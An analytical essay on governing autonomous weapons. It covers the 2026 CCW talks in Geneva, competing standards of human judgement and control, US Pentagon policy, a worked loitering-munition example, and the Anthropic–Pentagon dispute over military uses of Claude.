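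Civilians near the targets might want automation too. *Robots and Respect* discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced, because an army that says it will send either machines or badly trained soldiers has not given civilians a free choice. He argues that their preference for the machines doesn't justify attacking.

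Sparrow is right that the preference can't justify the attack, but it can still be a reason to choose one weapon over another if the attack will happen anyway. Similarly, a kidnapper should drive slowly if the hostage asks, even though the request doesn't mean the hostage has agreed to the kidnapping.

### What taking part could mean

Sahoo and colleagues propose committees of eight to ten people that could stop military uses of research, for example by refusing a grant or restricting a licence. Affected communities would appoint two or three members, who would receive pay, interpreters and access to independent lawyers. Every member would have an equal vote, so the others could outvote these representatives on every decision. A grant would go ahead if the committee failed to decide on it within 30 days. These rules fall well short of Sahoo and colleagues' own demand that affected populations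 hold the veto themselves. The committees would also have little power over a defence ministry that developed a weapon in its own laboratories.

More modest kinds of participation would be easier to arrange. Researchers could repeat the Australian study and tell half the participants to imagine living in the area where the drone operates. If those participants bought human approval much more often, designers would know how far the original answers depended on not being at risk from the weapon. Imagining a drone overhead is a poor substitute for living under one, but the experiment would cost little and would not require talking to an enemy.

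Armies could also publish data on the civilians they have harmed, including what those people were doing when a weapon hit them, so that designers could see which mistakes are common. Survivors could explain what the data leave out, such as why someone ran or how a group tried to show that it was unarmed. Neither the data nor the testimony would give survivors power over the design, and an army could collect their testimony and ignore it.

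Outside reviewers would make that harder. Many governments, including Australia's, already carry out legal reviews of new weapons, and they could let independent experts with security clearance choose some of the tests. The choice of tests can matter more than the overall score. If only ten of 1,000 test cases involve someone surrendering, a drone could bomb the person in all ten, make no other mistakes and still be 99 per cent accurate. A reviewer who had talked to survivors would know to ask for the results of those ten cases.

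## The Geneva talks and US policy: writing human judgement into rules

On 21 November 2026, diplomats in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Governments had been discussing these weapons for 13 years, and in September they had agreed that using them lawfully requires human judgement and control. They still disagree about what that means for a weapon that nobody can contact after launch, and about whether to put the requirement in a treaty.

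### How the talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Protocols attached to the convention set out the bans and limits on specific weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts discusses autonomous weapons and reports to the members, who can adopt a new protocol.

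The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that the other 127 support. The rule keeps the main military powers in the talks, and limits on weapons achieve little if the countries that make the weapons ignore them. But no state has to join a protocol it dislikes, so a government that blocks one is mainly preventing other countries from setting a standard that people could hold it to. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate on states that used the rule this way.

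Consensus also gives a single country leverage over who may speak. The Red Cross, United Nations bodies and campaign groups attend as observers. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that non-governmental organisations had no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions. It accepted them at that meeting only if they kept to their specialist subjects and did not accuse any member state, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Australia (2025) and 49 other countries had already protested that attempts to restrict observers kept taking over the convention's meetings.

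Observers also missed many of the discussions at the November conference, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, quoted in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). People who live where these weapons may strike therefore depend largely on their own governments to speak for them, and some governments won't do so.

### What the experts agreed

The expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years. Its draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide this, states should:

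- have a person in the chain of command assess the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning as it goes;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
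- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The group adopted a weaker version in September 2026. It still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, and the final version omits ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, and the terms "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". Some of the substance may have survived, since the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said when presenting the report that it still required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

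In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing weapons that armies could not use lawfully, leaving the matter for future negotiations. In a transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the verb "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

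Governments did reach a consensus in September, but it was partly an agreement on wording, because they interpreted the words that remained in different ways. Turkey, according to a United Nations transcript, stated that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

### The conference in November

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Seventh Review Conference open negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. About 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, had backed a call for negotiations in October with 163 states in favour,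 but the three opponents could veto the plan in Geneva.

Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, NPR reported. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether to make it a binding protocol.

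This is some progress, because the group's earlier task was only to draft elements of a possible instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. But the members must still reach consensus in 2028, and any of the three opponents could block a protocol again.

The opponents have reasons besides wanting to avoid restrictions. Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with them. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States says that human control is one way of complying with the law, not a legal duty in itself, and that governments interpret phrases about it differently. It would rather spell out the existing rules and specific measures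 for following them. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, reports that Australia agreed at an online meeting of the group that the law contains no separate duty of human control.

Austria replied that the convention exists to make new rules for new weapons. That is a good answer, because whether the law already requires human control doesn't determine whether it should. The American preference for specific measures is also hard to reconcile with the September cuts, which removed some of the specifics. American officials could reply that words such as "explainability" have no agreed legal meaning, but the group could have defined them.

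### The Red Cross's two bans

The ICRC relies more on specific rules than on a general phrase about control. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people directly. It would allow others with limits on what types of target they attack, where and how long they operate, and how many attacks they make. It also wants armies to keep these weapons away from civilians and make sure people can supervise them and step in.

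In its working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature". A rocket launcher qualifies because it has no civilian use. A building where the enemy keeps rockets does not, because it is a lawful target only while the enemy uses it that way. Under the proposal, a commander could still attack that building but could not send an autonomous weapon to look for similar ones.

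These limits keep machines from having to make many contested trade-offs, though not all, since a family may live next to a launcher. The ban on targeting people also draws an awkward distinction, because it forbids a weapon that searches for soldiers but allows one that searches for tanks, even if it kills the soldiers inside. The distinction makes more sense as a precaution against mistakes. Civilians don't drive tanks, but a person's status may not be visible from the air, and it can change in seconds if they are wounded or surrender.

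### Three phrases for human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude nominal control, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Human Rights Watch takes the phrase to mean control at the time of the attack, because someone has to judge then whether the civilian harm would be excessive. In its view, a switch for stopping the weapon counts as meaningful control only if the operator has time to use it.

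The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system, including the people in it, must respond to the moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the commander would call off a strike because of children nearby, the presence of children must change what the system does.
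- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon, and a person with a finger on the button may fail both. A driver who brakes out of habit can meet both if the habit responds to what is on the road and the driver knows what a car can do.

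Most of the expert group preferred "context-appropriate human judgement and control", though Austria and Belgium would have liked it to include "meaningful". Brazil defended the phrase, arguing that the control an army needs depends on the weapon, the place and the mission. Ireland gave the example of a weapon on the open sea, which may need less direct control than one in a city. Human Rights Watch objected that the level of control should determine where an army may use the weapon, not the other way round.

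Several governments distinguish judgement from control. For Australia and Britain, judgement means deciding whether, where and how to use the weapon, while control covers the means of limiting its effects. An officer who carefully decides to fire a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgement but has little control after launch.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy leaves out the word "control", and the directive does not define "appropriate". American officials have explained that the requirement means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that nobody has to operate it by hand.

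### One munition, four answers

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an operator sends one to search a 50-square-kilometre valley for rocket launchers for up to 40 minutes. Enemy jamming soon cuts the radio link. Half an hour later the munition finds a launcher beside a farmhouse where a family is asleep.

The operator chose only a category of target, so the munition is autonomous under the American directive. It also meets the expert group's description, though governments argued about this. Some wanted the description to cover only weapons that can "identify" a target as well as select and attack it. Austria pointed out that this would exclude four of the five loitering munitions the chair had used as examples. The December draft still included "identify".

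The three phrases, with the philosophers' conditions as a separate reading of "meaningful", give different answers about this munition and some variations on it:

| Would the standard permit it? | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Context-appropriate judgement and control" | Meaningful control at the time of attack | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed, recognises only launchers, valley with farms | Possibly | Probably not | No | No |
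| The same munition in an empty desert | Probably | Probably | No | Probably |
| Jammed, but breaks off if it detects civilians, valley with farms | Probably | Possibly | No | Probably, if it detects them reliably |
| Radio works, operator has five seconds to approve, valley with farms | Probably | Possibly | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The American phrase is the most permissive, because the commander can exercise the required judgement before launch. But the directive also requires commanders to follow the law of war, which might rule out the launch if the farms made excessive civilian deaths likely. The December draft would restrict the munition by area, time and type of target, and would make its use depend on whether the commander could anticipate what it would do among farmhouses.

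Human Rights Watch's reading rules out every version that has lost its radio link, even in the desert, because nobody can judge the particular strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions depend more on what the whole system can respond to. They could favour a munition that reliably aborts its attack when it detects civilians over one whose operator has five seconds to check a blurred picture. The strike on the school in Minab would fail the tracking condition even though people approved it, because nothing in the process responded to the fact that the building was a school.

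None of these standards specifies how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on a launcher, so someone would still have to set that limit, as with Arkin's table.

### What American policy allows

The directive allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person in the loop, but senior officials must review most of these weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. Exceptions include supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. The procedure is demanding, but it governs who approves a weapon more than what the weapon may do.

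In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but didn't publish the new version. Bloomberg reporters saw it, and according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any.

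The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This assurance and the doctrine could both be true, since the doctrine describes the future. But the assurance is about current practice, which the directive would let the Pentagon change.

The directive may soon change as well. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since the deadline passed in early September. It has meanwhile begun to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set near-term deadlines for the work, and the Pentagon wants the command to start operating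 by October 2027.

Chinese and American leaders may have reached their own understanding. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both leaders meant it, "involved" is a weak requirement, because the operator who launched the munition into the valley would meet it.

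### Anthropic's refusal

A contract dispute raised the same question in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude in that way, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. It then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

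Anthropic objected to the weapons because it doubted the models' competence, so better models could remove the objection. The Pentagon's argument was about who has the right to decide, though it was disputing a company's right rather than a machine's. The argument has some force, because voters can remove a president but not a company's executives, and few people would want a rifle manufacturer to choose whom soldiers may shoot.

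But a manufacturer often knows better than its customers how a product fails, and the army's legal right to use the product doesn't make it more reliable. A company may also decline to sell something, as long as the army can buy it from someone else. If the army can do that, though, the company's refusal gives civilians little protection. A rule that applied to the army would cover products from every supplier.

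### Speed, jamming and rivals

The case for flexibility is strongest when there is too little time for a person to act. Suppose 60 drones will reach a base within two minutes, and an operator needs eight seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve 15 shots, so at least 45 drones get through. An automatic gun might stop most of the drones, and it would put few civilians at risk if they arrive over open ground.

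The argument doesn't extend easily to attacks on buildings or people in towns. The commander at the edge of the town, for example, had until midnight. An attacker may sometimes have only minutes before a launcher moves, but must then weigh the advantage of acting fast against civilian harm, which is harder to do well in a hurry.

Jamming is a more general problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives it as a reason to want autonomous weapons, which could still operate where an enemy has cut communications. If every weapon needed approval at the moment of attack, the enemy could disable them all by jamming the radio links. This is a serious objection to Human Rights Watch's version of meaningful control, but not to binding rules in general. Limits on area, duration and type of target work without a radio link, and so does a device that destroys the munition after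 40 minutes.

Ukraine's army relies on drones along a heavily jammed front. It was still among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A government can evidently depend on these weapons without seeing binding rules as a threat to its defence.

The argument about rivals can support either side. Suppose an army gains an advantage by automating when its rival doesn't, but if both automate, the advantage disappears and both make more mistakes. Whatever its rival does, each army does better by automating, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. A country can't escape this by holding back alone, which is the American worry, but it could through an agreement that binds both countries.

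Such an agreement works only if each side has some confidence that the other is complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting, so cheating would be easy and each side would have reason to suspect the other. Still, armies follow other rules of war without inspectors in every unit, partly because their own lawyers and courts enforce them. Violating a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also leave more evidence than violating a rule about approval, since investigators could examine captured drones and see whom they had hit.

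Vague rules are less likely to become outdated as technology changes. The United States told the UN in 2024 that definitions based on technical criteria could soon become obsolete. A treaty defining autonomous weapons by the technology of 2013 might well have missed systems built on language models. But governments can also write a binding rule about what weapons do, such as "do not target people", without mentioning how they work.

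Making a rule binding is therefore a separate choice from making it precise. A treaty that required only "context-appropriate" control could constrain an army less than a detailed national policy, but the national policy is easier to abandon. The American president ordered a rewrite of the directive in 90 days, whereas a state leaving a CCW protocol must give a year's notice, and stays bound for longer if it is at war when the year ends.

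Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW instead of waiting for consensus there. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions both came from such negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly as a forum for autonomous weapons. A treaty made there could include the ICRC's two bans, but the United States, Russia and Israel probably wouldn't join. It might still put pressure on them, and it would bind member countries that might otherwise buy such weapons from them.

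The mine ban also shows how such a treaty can weaken. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because they fear an attack by Russia, which never joined. If Russia's army fielded drones that found and attacked soldiers without human approval, its neighbours would have a similar reason to leave a treaty banning such drones.
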